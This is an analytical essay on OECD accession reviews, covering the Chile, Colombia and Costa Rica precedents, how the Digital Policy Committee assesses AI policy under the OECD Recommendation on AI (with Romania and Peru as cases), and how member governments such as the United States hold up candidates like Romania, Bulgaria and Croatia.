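The roadmap mentions intellectual property, but the specific copyright obligations Colombia was asked to meet came from its trade agreement with the United States. Business at OECD argued that a candidate should carry out all its earlier commitments, including trade agreements, to show that it would keep its word. This is a fair test of a government's reliability, but it also lets a member use an OECD review to enforce a bilateral agreement.

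The Trade Committee had a draft opinion by the end of its April meeting and settled the text several weeks later, according to *Colombia officially joins OECD, becomes 37th member* by USCIB, an American business association. Inside Trade's *Colombia expected to win OECD accession approval next week* reports that the committee approved the opinion although the US government and industry groups still had concerns. Later in May, the Council invited Colombia to join.

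Colombia had not met all the demands when it was invited to join. Santos signed a new copyright law, Law 1915, on 12 July 2018, after the invitation. American officials later raised truck scrapping and intellectual property again in talks under the trade agreement, according to USTR's *United States and Colombia Meet*. The United States therefore used the review to press its case but did not insist on a complete settlement before the invitation.

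### Costa Rica

Costa Rica had been seeking membership since 2010, The Tico Times reports. Twenty-two committees reviewed it, the same as Colombia's except for regional development. The terms were slightly stricter. Costa Rica could still ask for time to carry out an instrument, but the Council expected it to accept as many instruments as possible without asking for time.

Costa Rica passed its main laws late in the process. Law 9699 of June 2019 made companies liable for bribery, as laws in Chile and Colombia already did. Another law that year strengthened the competition authorities, and in February 2020 Costa Rica created a deposit insurance fund and rules for dealing with failing banks. The OECD Council invited it to join on 15 May 2020.

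### Why Chile was faster

| | Chile | Colombia | Costa Rica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap | 30 November 2007 | 19 September 2013 | 8 July 2015 |
| Invitation | 15 December 2009 | 25 May 2018 | 15 May 2020 |
| Membership | 7 May 2010 | 28 April 2020 | 25 May 2021 |
| Months from roadmap to invitation | 24 | 56 | 58 |
| Months from invitation to membership | 5 | 23 | 12 |
| Reviewing committees | 20 | 23 | 22 |
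| Principal laws | Company liability for bribery (20,393); tax access to bank records (20,406); company governance (20,382); Codelco (20,392) | Company liability for foreign bribery (1778 of 2016); spirits (1816 of 2016); copyright (1915 of 2018, after the invitation) | Company liability for bribery (9699); competition authorities (9736); deposit insurance and failing banks (9816) |

Disputes over labour and trade cannot fully explain Colombia's slow progress, although they are the most visible reason for it. Costa Rica took two months longer to receive an invitation, even though it did not have Colombia's record of violence against trade unionists.

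Both countries faced more committees and stricter terms than Chile, but the new terms did not slow every candidate. Lithuania, whose roadmap dates from the same day as Costa Rica's, finished its committee reviews about two years before Costa Rica's invitation. Lithuania was already a member of the European Union, and EU law covered many of the same subjects. The length of a review probably depends more on how far the country starts from OECD standards than on the number of committees.

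How far a candidate starts from OECD standards also varies by subject. Chile was well behind on bribery in 2007, but its legislature could fix most of the problems the working group had identified. Colombia could also pass a bribery law, but it could not move most of its workforce into formal jobs through legislation, so the OECD's labour committee had to decide how much unfinished work to accept.

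A candidate country also needs votes in its legislature. Chile's Congress passed the key laws in time for Bachelet's deadline, but only by setting aside the wider bill on state companies. In Costa Rica, President Carlos Alvarado's party won only 10 of the 57 seats in the 2018 election, so every accession law needed support from other parties.

Santos also had a deadline, since his term ended in August 2018. A deadline gives a government a strong reason to finish its reforms, but it also lets members see when the government will be most willing to make concessions. Switzerland raised its objection days before the Council considered Chile's case, and Lighthizer sent his list two months before what Colombia hoped would be its last Trade Committee meeting. Switzerland settled for a statement, but the United States had a long list and companies that wanted results. The Trade Committee was the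 last of the 23 committees reviewing Colombia to give its opinion.

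## How AI policy is reviewed now

The OECD reviews AI policy when a country applies to join, but AI is a small part of the process. The Digital Policy Committee is mainly responsible for this review, and the OECD's Recommendation on AI is one of the 240 legal instruments in Indonesia's self-assessment. The Peruvian officials who deal with the committee say their hardest problem is telecoms regulation.

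### The Digital Policy Committee's principles

The OECD gives the committee six Core Principles in Indonesia's roadmap, and only the first mentions AI. It asks for policies, institutions and laws that support an inclusive digital transformation. These include policies to encourage investment in digital technologies, as well as their development, uptake and "responsible use", "in particular trustworthy artificial intelligence systems". The other five principles cover:

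- fast, secure and affordable broadband;
- a safe online environment, especially for children and other vulnerable people;
- better access to data and more sharing of it;
- privacy, and co-operation with other countries in enforcing privacy laws;
- the security of information systems and networks.

Some of these matter for AI even though they don't mention it. For example, rules on data sharing affect what data developers can use to train a model, and privacy law limits it. The committee could therefore raise AI under several headings, or finish a review having said little about it.

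The first principle covers both promoting and controlling AI. A government can respond with a fund for AI start-ups, a law against harmful uses, or both, and the principle sets no minimum for either. The Council's list of priorities is even less specific. For Indonesia and Argentina, the OECD describes the digital priority as an inclusive digital economy and international co-operation, without mentioning AI.

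### The Recommendation on AI

The committee's main text on AI is the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, the first intergovernmental standard in the field. Ministers adopted it in May 2019, after more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society had worked on the principles.

The Recommendation has two parts. The first contains five principles for "AI actors", a term that covers anyone with an active role in an AI system's life, including the organisations that deploy it:

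- AI should benefit people and the planet, for example by reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
- AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and should keep systems open to human oversight.
- They should tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and give those it harms enough information to challenge its output.
- Systems should not pose unreasonable safety or security risks, even under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.
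- AI actors should be accountable for their systems, keep records of data and decisions, and manage risks at every stage.

The second part has five recommendations to governments, which are easier for a committee to review because they concern what the state itself does. The table's right-hand column gives examples of evidence a candidate could offer.

| Recommendation to governments | Possible evidence |
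|---|---|
| Invest in AI research and development | Research budgets; grants for work on trustworthy AI |
| Foster an ecosystem for AI, including data, computing and networks | Public datasets; a national computing centre |
| Shape a policy environment that supports trustworthy AI | An AI law or guidelines; a scheme for testing systems under supervision |
| Build skills and prepare for changes in the labour market | Training courses, with the number of people they reach; support for displaced workers |
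| Co-operate internationally | Work on technical standards; comparable statistics on AI |

As of September 2026, the Council had revised the Recommendation twice. In November 2023 it updated the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that the text covers generative AI. In May 2024 it added passages on misinformation, misuse, environmental sustainability, and the means to override or shut down a system.

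The Recommendation is not legally binding, and its wording makes it hard to breach. Governments "should consider" long-term public investment, for example, and should review their rules "as appropriate". A government that considered the investment and decided against it would arguably have complied. A candidate has to accept the Recommendation or agree a reservation, but the committee can rarely show from the text alone that a candidate falls short. It has to judge whether the candidate's policies are good enough compared with those of members.

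Members' AI policies differ widely. According to the OECD (2024), Israel and the United Kingdom have principles that apply across sectors, while the European Union has its AI Act, a detailed law that uses the OECD's definition of an AI system. A candidate could point to either approach as OECD practice, so the committee would find it hard to require a candidate to pass a general AI law.

### How the OECD tracks adherence

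By December 2023, all 38 OECD members and eight other countries had adhered to the Recommendation: Argentina, Brazil, Egypt, Malta, Peru, Romania, Singapore and Ukraine. Four of the eight were candidates for membership. Bulgaria and Croatia, also candidates, had not adhered, and neither had Indonesia or Thailand. Any country can adhere, and Egypt's adherence suggests that the OECD does not apply the like-mindedness condition to adherence the way it does to membership.

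The OECD tracks how governments carry out the Recommendation mainly through a survey. Twice a year it invites a contact point in each country to report new AI policies, with details such as each policy's description, budget and target group. The answers go into a public database, which in January 2024 held 1,020 initiatives from 70 jurisdictions. Adherents and the European Union had reported 850 of these. Of the 46 adherents, 41 had a national AI strategy.

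The OECD concluded from this that adherents were implementing the Recommendation. The numbers show that governments have been active, but they are much weaker evidence of results, because each government describes its own programmes and a small pilot counts the same as a national strategy. The OECD also found that few countries had set up ways to monitor and evaluate their AI strategies.

Romania's entry is a good example of this kind of evidence. *Romania's National Strategy on Artificial Intelligence (SN-IA) 2024–2027* (2025) describes a commission of 34 central public institutions that monitors the strategy, and requires each institution to carry out an action plan in its own field. Romania's contact point added the entry in July 2025 and updated it a year later. A reviewer can learn from the entry who is responsible for what, and then ask the 34 institutions what they have done.

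### Romania's opinion

The Digital Policy Committee adopted its formal opinion on Romania on 19 November 2024. According to Outsourcing Today's *Romania gets the formal green light of the OECD for digital policies*, the evaluation covered four areas:

- the governance of emerging technologies, with a focus on AI;
- open data, and the use of aggregated public data to create new products and services;
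- cyber security;
- digital skills.

AI was therefore a substantial part of this review, more so than the Core Principles would suggest. Ninety representatives of 37 Romanian public institutions, including the cyber security directorate and the authority for digitalisation, attended the meeting in person or online.

The committee's opinions are unpublished, so what it asked Romania to change on AI is not public. Its background reports on the current candidates do not seem to be available either. Other committees have been more open. The OECD has published the Regulatory Policy Committee's findings and recommendations on Peru and a background report for the Health Committee's review of Bulgaria. The confidentiality rules would allow a similar report on digital policy.

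The OECD has published other work on digital policy in Romania, but it is no substitute for a review of AI policy. The *Digital Government Review of Romania* makes recommendations in four areas, none of which is AI: how the state governs its digital transformation, skills, the use of data, and public services.

Romania's institutions changed soon after the committee assessed them. Bogdan Ivan, who led the country's delegation, was minister for research, innovation and digitalisation at the time. Within months, the government had moved digital policy and the AI strategy to a new economy ministry, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*. The move may not have affected the strategy, but an opinion on a country's institutions can go out of date quickly.

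### What the committee asked of Peru

Peru's review is easier to follow because officials explained it to a congressional committee in August 2025 and Congress published their slides and a transcript. Peru had presented its progress in Paris that April, and the Digital Policy Committee sent recommendations in July.

*Recomendaciones Comité de Política Digital (DPC) OCDE* (2025), a set of slides from Peru's Secretaría de Gobierno y Transformación Digital, goes through 11 OECD legal instruments and what Peru was doing about each. The instruments cover broadband, children online, public sector information, data sharing, health data, government access to personal data, security vulnerabilities, spam, privacy, cryptography and electronic authentication. The OECD's Recommendation on AI is not among them. Where the slides list the Digital Policy Committee's own requests, they mention AI only in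 a general remark that Peru needs to work on strategies for AI, digital security, data governance and other subjects.

The committee may have been satisfied with Peru's position on the Recommendation, or it may have thought other problems were more urgent. Either way, its request for a strategy must come from the comparison with best practice, because the Recommendation does not tell governments to write one.

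In the transcript, the Congreso del Perú's *1.ª Sesión Extraordinaria* (2025), Jaime Honores, the head of the digital office, calls the broadband recommendation the most delicate and complicated. The OECD thought the transport and communications ministry's functions overlapped with those of Osiptel, the telecoms regulator, but the ministry disagreed. Osiptel, which the OECD had consulted separately, complained that the ministry ignored its advice on tenders for radio spectrum. Peru offered to make the regulator's opinions binding, but Honores's colleague Patricia Gamio believed the OECD wanted a much stronger regulator. She had pointed out that Mexico, an OECD member, has a similar system, but this apparently did not persuade the OECD.

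Accession reviewers who question both a regulator and its ministry may learn that the ministry disregards the regulator's advice, even if the advisory role set out in law looks reasonable. Reviewers could use the same method on a new AI regulator, by asking how often a ministry had followed its recommendations.

The reviewers also looked at how many people a programme reached. Peru had presented a programme to interest girls in science and technology, which had reached 6,000 of them. The OECD praised the programme but considered the number low for a country of more than 33 million people, and told Peru not to forget boys and teachers.

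AI came up at the hearing mainly through a bill to add it to the school curriculum. Gamio presented the bill under the OECD recommendation on children in the digital environment. She said the OECD wanted more training in emerging technologies and AI, and that this bill and another on the risks of digital devices would bring Peru fully into line. The chair of the congressional committee promised to push both bills forward and to argue that they were crucial for accession. The recommendation is not about AI, so a review of another subject can lead a candidate to change its AI policy.

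### Peru's AI law as evidence

Peru passed a general AI law, Law 31814, while it was a candidate, and its digital office listed the law among the results of alignment with the OECD. The detailed rules that followed ban AI systems that manipulate or discriminate, carry out unauthorised surveillance or cause lethal harm, according to Osterling's *Entra en vigencia el Reglamento sobre el uso de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2026), an alert from a Peruvian law firm. They also define high-risk uses and give officials in public bodies specific duties, such as checking data quality and managing security risks. Montezuma's *Tablero digital 2026* (2026) gives 10 September 2026 as the first compliance deadline, which applied to health, education, justice, security, and the economy and finance.

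Peru has binding rules on AI, which the Recommendation does not require. But the OECD's Digital Government Outlook says Peru had not yet reported a national AI strategy or instruments to make the government's use of AI transparent. Peru had adhered to the Recommendation by 2023, so adherence alone did not mean that these were in place.

Peru had completed seven of its 23 reviews by late June 2026, and digital policy was not among them, according to Andina's *Foreign Affairs Ministry* (2026). Contexto reports that Peru's accession envoy, Ana María Sánchez, named digital transformation as one of the areas where the country still faced challenges. There is no sign that AI was the main obstacle, and the dispute over the telecoms regulator alone could have kept the digital policy review open.

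The Digital Government Outlook also shows that more than one OECD committee works on AI policy. The Outlook draws on an index that the Public Governance Committee approved. According to the OECD, the index measures strategies, policy levers, implementation and monitoring across government. Its 2025 OECD average leaves out Germany and the United States, so the comparison with members is incomplete.

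### Other candidates

Bulgaria began preparing for the digital review before it was a candidate. In November 2021 the government set up a working group on digitalisation and AI as part of its accession work (Bulgaria's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Government designates the Deputy Prime Minister for EU Funds Management*, 2021). Bulgaria's main AI policy document dates from December 2020, before the current generation of AI models, according to the OECD's country note on Bulgaria. Croatia was still writing its AI plan when the OECD surveyed EU countries in 2024, though its general digital strategy already covered AI.

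Neither gap is necessarily serious for accession, because Bulgaria, Croatia and Romania are EU members and the AI Act applies to them directly. The committee can assume that much of the legal framework is in place and concentrate on whether each country has an authority with enough staff to enforce it.

Brazil and Indonesia have to rely on their own rules. Brazil had adhered to the Recommendation by 2023 and had a committee to oversee its AI strategy, but Indonesia had not adhered by then. Neither country needs a general AI law to claim alignment, since under the Recommendation governments should review and adapt their rules but can choose what form those rules take.

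Brazil's review also shows how quickly a self-assessment on AI can become outdated. Brazil dated its memorandum 30 September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the Council has since revised the Recommendation twice. If Brazil, like Indonesia, must reassess itself against revised instruments, it would have to update its answer on the Recommendation. But it would not have to reassess itself in response to developments in AI that did not lead to a revision.

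### Joining the Global Partnership on AI

The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence is an intergovernmental group launched in 2020 to connect AI research with policy. In July 2024, its members and the OECD agreed to combine it with the OECD's work on AI. OECD countries and the partnership's existing members now take part as equals, so a country can belong to the partnership without being an OECD member.

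The partnership's membership test covers only AI. A country that wants to join is expected to commit to the values in the Recommendation on AI, and the existing members decide whether to admit the country. This commitment has not always meant formally adhering to the Recommendation. India, a founding member in 2020, was not on the OECD's list of adherents in December 2023.

This test is much lighter than OECD accession. An applicant does not have to satisfy 25 committees or pass new laws first, which makes it easier to bring in countries that are far from OECD membership. But the other members learn little from the application beyond what the government says it supports. A country can also take part in some of the discussions without passing the test. Outsourcing Today's *Minister Bogdan Ivan spoke before over 50 ministers* reports that Romania's minister attended a ministerial meeting of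 the partnership in Paris at France's invitation.

### What the reviews can and cannot establish

An accession review can establish whether a country has an AI strategy, which laws apply, which office enforces them and whether that office has money and staff. With enough questions, reviewers can also find out whether other parts of the government listen to that office. A determined committee can check most of this through documents and interviews.

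The accession procedure does not test whether a particular AI model is safe. Suppose a hospital in Lima buys an AI system that reads chest scans. The Digital Policy Committee can check that Peru's rules cover health care and ask who supervises the hospital. To find out whether the system misses tumours, someone would have to test it on scans with known diagnoses, and again after each major update. The delegates are policy officials, but the committee could ask whether Peru has a laboratory able to run these tests.

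Reviewers also can't measure how much computing power a country has for AI. The Recommendation treats computing infrastructure as something for governments to encourage, and the OECD's survey covers policies and budgets. A government might report that it had paid for a national supercomputer, but reviewers still wouldn't know how many chips were in private data centres or how much capacity local companies rented abroad. The Secretariat could ask for figures, but it would have to take the answers largely on trust, because the roadmap provides for information-gathering and discussion but gives nobody the right to inspect a data centre.

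The committee also cannot tell whether AI laboratories follow the Recommendation. Under it, companies should manage risks and keep their systems traceable, but they do not formally sign up to it or report to the committee. A review can establish that a regulator has the power to demand a laboratory's safety records, but the regulator must find out whether those records are accurate.

Accession reviews also do not cover most of the leading laboratories. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based in the United States, which never had to pass a review because it helped to found the OECD. The strongest Chinese developers are not covered because China is not a candidate. The committee can use accession reviews to ask Peru or Indonesia how they regulate the use of these companies' models, but not to ask the governments of the countries where the models are made.

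## When a member government withholds agreement

Romania had 24 of its 25 formal opinions by 2 April 2026, but in early December it was still waiting for the last one, from the Trade Committee. Bulgaria and Croatia are waiting for the same committee, and Bulgaria's ambassador to the European Union has said publicly that the United States has not yet given its consent for any of the three.

A member government can hold up a candidate at two points. The committees adopt their formal opinions by consensus, so one delegation can block an opinion, and the Council must be unanimous to invite a country to join. At either point, the government's reasons may be unrelated to the candidate's laws.

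### Romania's last opinion

OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann visited Bucharest on 16 March 2026 and said he intended to send Romania its invitation in June, before the Council meeting, according to Agerpres' *OECD's Cormann plans to extend invitation for Romania to join OECD*. When ministers from the member countries met in Paris on 3 and 4 June, Romania still lacked the trade opinion and did not receive its invitation.

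Romania's leaders gave different accounts of its position. *RADR 2026* (Lupițu, 2026) reports that the interim foreign minister, Oana Țoiu, told a gathering of the country's diplomats on 31 August that Romania had 24 of the 25 formal opinions. The next day, President Nicușor Dan told the same gathering that Romania had met all 25 sets of technical conditions and was waiting for the political decision. *România a bifat toate condițiile tehnice pentru OCDE* (Gheorghe, 2026) reports the president's claim but also gives the number of opinions as only 24.

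Both statements could be true. Țoiu was counting opinions that committees had adopted, while Dan was probably giving his government's view that it had done everything the committees wanted. But the Trade Committee decides whether Romania meets the trade conditions, and it had not yet said that Romania met them.

Romania's chief negotiator, Luca Niculescu, gave a third account in October, when he was also prime minister-designate. He said Romania was technically ready but still had one "small detail" to resolve, which would be simpler with a fully empowered government (Agerpres' *PM-designate Niculescu on Romania's accession to OECD* (2026)). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States was the only obstacle. He may have meant an unfinished Romanian reform, or that a full government could negotiate better with Washington.

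By 7 December Niculescu was prime minister, and Romania still did not have the opinion. He met the OECD Council in Paris that day and said afterwards that the Council had probably never discussed a candidate for so long. He hoped for consensus on trade as soon as possible, according to Agerpres' *PM Niculescu* (2026), but did not say which government was preventing it.

### What is known about the American position

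The Bulgarian ambassador, Rumen Aleksandrov, told a meeting of EU trade ministers in Brussels on 30 November that the Trade Committee was still waiting for American consent for all three EU candidates, according to Večernji list's *SAD blokira ulazak Hrvatske u OECD, iza svega stoji Trump*. The US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, joined part of the meeting by video.

On 8 December the Croatian press reported that the United States was blocking Croatia's entry. The Croatian government did not deny it. It said in a written reply that the EU candidates' difficulty had mostly to do with trade relations between the EU and the United States, and that Greer's office was responsible on the American side (tportal's *Amerikanci blokiraju ulazak Hrvatske u OECD* (2026)). Economy Minister Ante Šušnjar said the same day that the cause was neither a dispute between Croatia and the United States nor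 a weakness in Croatia's bid (Xinhua's *Croatia says OECD bid remains on track despite procedural delay* (2026)).

| Claim | Source | How well established |
|---|---|---|
| Romania lacks only the trade opinion | Romania's prime minister | On the record, and consistent with every count since April |
| The committee is waiting for US consent for all three countries | Bulgaria's EU ambassador | A public statement, but by an official of a candidate |
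| The main cause is EU-US trade friction | Croatian government | On the record, but the view of an interested party |
| The delay began in March 2025 | Croatian press | A press account |
| What the United States wants in return | Nobody on the record | Unknown |

The United States does not seem to have explained its position in public. In June, USTR's *Ambassador Greer to Travel to France for the OECD Ministerial Council Meeting* (2026) announced that Greer would attend the meeting and discuss "fair, balanced, and reciprocal trade" with other governments on the sidelines. It did not mention enlargement, and neither do the headlines of the statements that USTR issued in late October and early November. Hurley (2026), the nominee to represent the United States at the OECD, told senators that the organisation should guide its members towards "pro-growth tax, regulatory and energy policies",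 a view of the OECD's purpose that Romania could probably accept.

The United States has not publicly detailed any objection, but committee discussions are confidential, so its delegation may have given the Trade Committee a full list of complaints. The three candidates have not mentioned such a list, though they would have some reason to keep quiet about one that embarrassed them.

No single dispute explains the whole delay to Croatia's accession, so it is hard to predict what would end it. Oslobođenje's *Nova odluka Washingtona, SAD blokirale ulazak Hrvatske u OECD* (2026), which retells a report in the Croatian daily Jutarnji list, traces the delay to March 2025, when the Trade Committee postponed a vote on Croatia. If that is right, the delay began before President Trump announced his broadest tariffs on EU goods that April. It also continued after a deal later in 2025 that was meant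 to settle the tariff dispute. The United States capped its additional tariffs on EU products at 15%, including those on cars, which had been 25%. The European Parliament then froze its consideration of the deal, and Greer reportedly criticised the EU for being slow, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Tariff and Trade Framework Agreements with Europe*.

Croatia also has reviews to finish besides trade. The government says it has met all the technical criteria and aligned its policies with 272 OECD legal instruments, but 4 of the 25 committees reviewing it have not finished. Finance Minister Tomislav Ćorić expects them to finish by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to 24sata's *SAD blokira ulazak Hrvatske u OECD zbog trgovinskog spora*. If the United States agreed tomorrow, Romania would have all its committee opinions, but Croatia would still need three. Bulgaria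 had finished only 18 reviews as of May.

### Why the candidates cannot settle an EU trade dispute

EU countries share one external tariff, and the European Commission negotiates trade agreements for all 27 of them. So if the American objection concerns EU tariffs or EU product rules, Romania cannot remove it by passing a law. Colombia, which faced a list of American trade demands in 2018, could end its truck-scrapping rule or change its copyright law itself.

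The United States could argue that it makes no difference whether Romania or the EU sets the rules, because the Trade Committee reviews market access and the effect on American exporters is the same either way. But 22 OECD members belong to the EU and have the same trade policy as Romania. One of them, Lithuania, completed its committee reviews in April 2018, during Trump's first term. The United States accepted Lithuania then, so it would have to explain what has changed or why Romania is different.

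One possible explanation is that a company has a fair complaint about Croatia's courts, customs offices or public tenders, which EU countries still run themselves. A specific complaint would be much easier to assess than general friction between the EU and the United States, and Croatia could do something about it. Another possible explanation is that EU trade policy has changed since 2018.

### Blocking in a committee and blocking in the Council

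A government that wants to stop a candidate can usually do so more easily in a committee. The committee discusses its opinion behind closed doors, and a delegation can say it needs more time or information without ever having to vote against the country. The committee then issues no opinion, and outsiders cannot tell whether a government is blocking the candidate or the candidate has not finished its reforms.

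By the time the Council decides whether to invite a candidate, every committee has given a favourable opinion. A member government can still refuse, but it has to do so in front of 37 others. Its own officials have already agreed in every committee that the candidate is ready, so the other governments will know that its reason is not technical.

Where an objection arises also depends on which part of a government makes it. Trade officials attend the Trade Committee, so the American agency that runs the tariff negotiations with the EU also has a say over Romania's trade opinion. Other American officials sat on the committees that approved Romania's policies on tax, investment and public governance in early 2026, and none of them blocked an opinion. The United States therefore does not appear to object to everything about Romania, but one missing opinion is enough to hold up its accession.

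The other members have few ways around this. The Secretary-General can announce a target date but cannot consent on a government's behalf. If Romania's roadmap is like Indonesia's, the Council receives the opinions as a single package, so it cannot easily go ahead with only 24 of them. It could amend the roadmap to drop the trade opinion, but that would presumably need consensus too, which the United States could withhold as a Council member.

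Even a candidate with no reforms left to make must keep paying charges and submitting additional self-assessments while it waits, at least under Indonesia's terms. The committee opinions it has already received also get older. The Digital Policy Committee approved Romania's policies in November 2024, so that opinion was more than two years old by December 2026.

### Russia

Russia's case went to the Council openly. Russia received its roadmap in 2007 but did not even join the World Trade Organization until August 2012, and its OECD reviews were still going on in early 2014.

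The Council halted Russia's accession process over Crimea in March 2014, but Russia formally remained a candidate for almost eight years, until it invaded Ukraine in 2022. No reform of its competition law or insurance market could have restarted the reviews during that time.

Objecting to the candidate's accession after it seized part of a neighbouring country was a legitimate political objection. Judging the seizure was not the job of any committee, since the Council handles questions of shared values itself. It would have been strange for the Fisheries Committee and the others to continue their reviews as if nothing had happened.

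The Council was not consistent, however. Russia fought a war with Georgia in August 2008, less than a year after receiving its roadmap, and its accession process continued. The roadmaps set no threshold for how serious a breach of values must be to interrupt the process. Members have to decide case by case, and a candidate cannot know in advance which breaches they will tolerate.

Formally halting a candidate also takes more agreement than quietly delaying it. Every member had to accept the decision on Russia or abstain, whereas a single government could have had almost the same effect by refusing to approve one opinion. But because the decision was formal, Russia, the other candidates and the public all knew who had stopped the process, when and why.

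### Indonesia and Israel

Israel has no diplomatic relations with Indonesia and could have stopped the Council from opening discussions with it, but did not. Under the roadmap, bilateral disputes should not impede Indonesia's accession.

In April 2024 the Israeli press reported that Cormann had assured Israel in writing that Indonesia would have to establish diplomatic relations with every member before the Council decided whether to admit it. Indonesia's foreign ministry replied that it had no plans for relations with Israel. In May 2025 President Prabowo Subianto said Indonesia would be ready to recognise Israel once Israel recognised a Palestinian state.

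The reported assurance and the roadmap are hard to reconcile. If Indonesia must recognise Israel before it can join, a bilateral issue is an impediment. One possible answer is that recognition is not really a bilateral matter, because OECD members work together every day and a new member must be willing to deal with all of them. On that view, the clause covers disputes such as those over fishing rights or a border, but not a refusal to have relations at all.

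That argument has some force. In October 2025 Indonesia refused visas to Israeli gymnasts who were due to compete in the world championships in Jakarta. The OECD holds meetings in member countries, and other members could reasonably worry about whether Israeli officials would be able to attend one in Indonesia.

But OECD work does not strictly require diplomatic relations. Colombia remained a member after breaking off relations with Israel in May 2024, and officials from both countries kept their seats on the same committees. If members are mainly concerned about meetings, they could ask Indonesia for something narrower, such as a binding promise to admit delegates from every member state. Indonesia could promise this without recognising Israel, and reviewers could check whether it had kept the promise.

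The roadmap clause will not settle the matter by itself. It states what "should" happen, gives nobody the power to decide whether an issue is bilateral, and does not remove Israel's vote. The clause is mainly useful as an argument, because Indonesia and its supporters can quote it to Israel, which agreed to it along with everyone else.

Israel's possible veto of Indonesia's membership has had no visible effect so far. Indonesia does not expect to finish its technical review before 2029, and the final decision comes after that. Israel could object much earlier, because it has a delegate on each of the 25 or so committees, but there is no public sign that it has.

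### Do vetoes make the reviews pointless?

If one government can keep out a country that has satisfied the reviewers, the technical review can seem to do no more than make a political choice look technical. A country's ministries may spend years on questionnaires and its parliament may pass dozens of laws, only for the outcome to depend on a tariff dispute over which the country has little influence.

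The case for the reviews is that they limit what a member can plausibly object to. As committees issue their opinions, the remaining disagreement becomes narrower and easier to see, and the candidate builds a record it can show other governments.

Romania's case partly supports both sides. The reviews have clearly narrowed the disagreement. An American official could hardly complain now about Romania's tax rules or corporate governance, because American delegates have already accepted the committees' findings on them. Niculescu has also cited the record, telling the Council that Romania has finished 24 of 25 chapters. He also says the country has carried out more than 100 reforms during the process. But so far this record has not been enough to secure the last opinion.

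The reviews have done less to make the objection visible. Anyone could see from the count of opinions that trade was missing, but not who was responsible or why. Aleksandrov, an official of one of the affected countries, named the United States some 20 months after the Trade Committee reportedly postponed its vote on Croatia. For most of that time, an outsider could reasonably have assumed that the candidates still had work to do on trade.

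Making a veto visible also helps only if the objecting government minds being seen to object. A government that wants credit at home for standing up to Brussels, or for insisting on recognition from Jakarta, may be happy for its veto to be known. In Indonesia's case, a complete set of favourable opinions would leave Israel's objection as the only obstacle, but Israel might be comfortable defending it in public.

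Once the Council had acted, the technical record in Russia's case no longer mattered, and few people would argue that it should have. The reviews did matter before then, because Russia needed the committees' approval and still did not have it when the political crisis came in 2014. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the earlier delay was due to Russian law and how much to members' doubts about Russia.

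Colombia is the best example for defenders of the reviews, because the United States eventually allowed the trade opinion on Colombia to go forward even though some American demands had not been met.

The cases suggest that a country cannot join the OECD without satisfying the review committees, however much support it has in the Council. Satisfying them does not guarantee membership, because every member government must still agree.

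The greater danger may be to later reviews. Indonesia, Thailand and Argentina must now decide how much political effort to spend on difficult reforms. If their governments conclude from Romania's experience that a country can make the reforms and still be refused for unrelated reasons, they may put off the most unpopular laws until they are more confident of an invitation.

Members have good reasons to keep some kind of veto, since they cannot expel a country they regret admitting. An organisation that relies on persuasion would also struggle to work with a country admitted over the objection of one of its largest members. Different voting rules would change the balance but create other problems.

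These arguments support a veto in the Council, but they apply much less well to the committees. The Council is supposed to learn from a formal opinion whether a country meets the standards in one field. If a government withholds the opinion for political reasons, the Council learns nothing reliable about the candidate from its absence. The United States could let the Trade Committee record its findings on Romania and then refuse its consent in the Council, which would still keep Romania out but would make the reason clear to everybody.

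### How to recognise a political objection

An outsider can rarely prove what a government's motives are. It is easier to look at the objection itself, and three things suggest that it is technical:

- **A named instrument.** The government points to a particular OECD text or Core Principle and says which national rule or practice falls short of it.
- **A stated remedy.** It says what the candidate has to change, and the change is within the candidate's power.
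- **Equal treatment.** It has asked the same of comparable candidates, and existing members generally meet the standard.

The table applies these signs to the objections in this section.

| Objection | Named instrument | Stated remedy | Equal treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States: trade opinions for Romania, Bulgaria and Croatia | None made public | None made public | Doubtful, since Lithuania passed in 2018 as an EU member |
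| Council: Russia in 2014 | Shared values, but no committee's instrument | No change to Russia's economic laws would have been enough | Doubtful, since the 2008 war did not halt the process |
| Israel: Indonesia's entry | None, and the roadmap points the other way | Reportedly, diplomatic relations with all members | Doubtful, since Colombia stayed a member without them |

The signs are not foolproof. A government could call almost any commercial complaint a "market access" issue and appear to have named a standard. A clear remedy can still serve one country's exporters, as with Colombia's truck-scrapping rule. Equal treatment is probably the hardest of the three to fake, because anyone can compare a demand with what existing members do.

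A political objection can be justified, as Russia's case shows. But a candidate needs to know whether an objection is technical or political, because more evidence and better laws can answer a technical one, while a political one needs diplomacy, often by other governments. If EU-US trade friction is the cause of the current delay, the European Commission can do more about Romania's last opinion than any Romanian ministry can.

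A candidate can ask the committee's chair for a letter setting out what is still missing. If the chair names a law, the government can amend it. If the chair cannot name anything, the candidate can cite that to the other members as evidence that it has finished its own work. Romania, Bulgaria and Croatia could each publish such a letter if the OECD agreed, which would confirm or correct much of what is now known only from Croatian newspapers and an ambassador's remark.

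## Invitation, ratification and reporting after entry

After the last committee adopts its formal opinion, a candidate still needs the Council's invitation and its own parliament's approval. After joining, it may have to report to the committees for years. In September 2025, more than four years after joining, Costa Rica still had unfinished commitments on chemicals and financial consumer protection.

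### From the last opinion to membership

The candidate first sends the Secretary-General its Final Statement. Under the OECD roadmap for Indonesia, the government uses this document to accept the obligations of membership, record any agreed reservations and name the optional OECD bodies it wants to join. It can also include extra undertakings raised in the discussions, such as the one Switzerland wanted from Chile in 2009.

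The Secretary-General then gives the Council one package, which contains:

- a general report on the accession process, with a recommendation to the Council;
- the Final Statement;
- the formal opinions of all the reviewing committees;
- a report by the Secretariat on legal instruments that no committee has reviewed.

The Council decides unanimously whether to invite the country and on what terms, including which committees will receive reports after entry. If it issues an invitation, the country and the OECD sign an accession agreement, made up mainly of the Final Statement and the Council's decision. The country ratifies the agreement under its own constitution and deposits its instrument of accession with the French government, the Convention's depositary. The country becomes a member that day, and the Council adopts a resolution recording the date.

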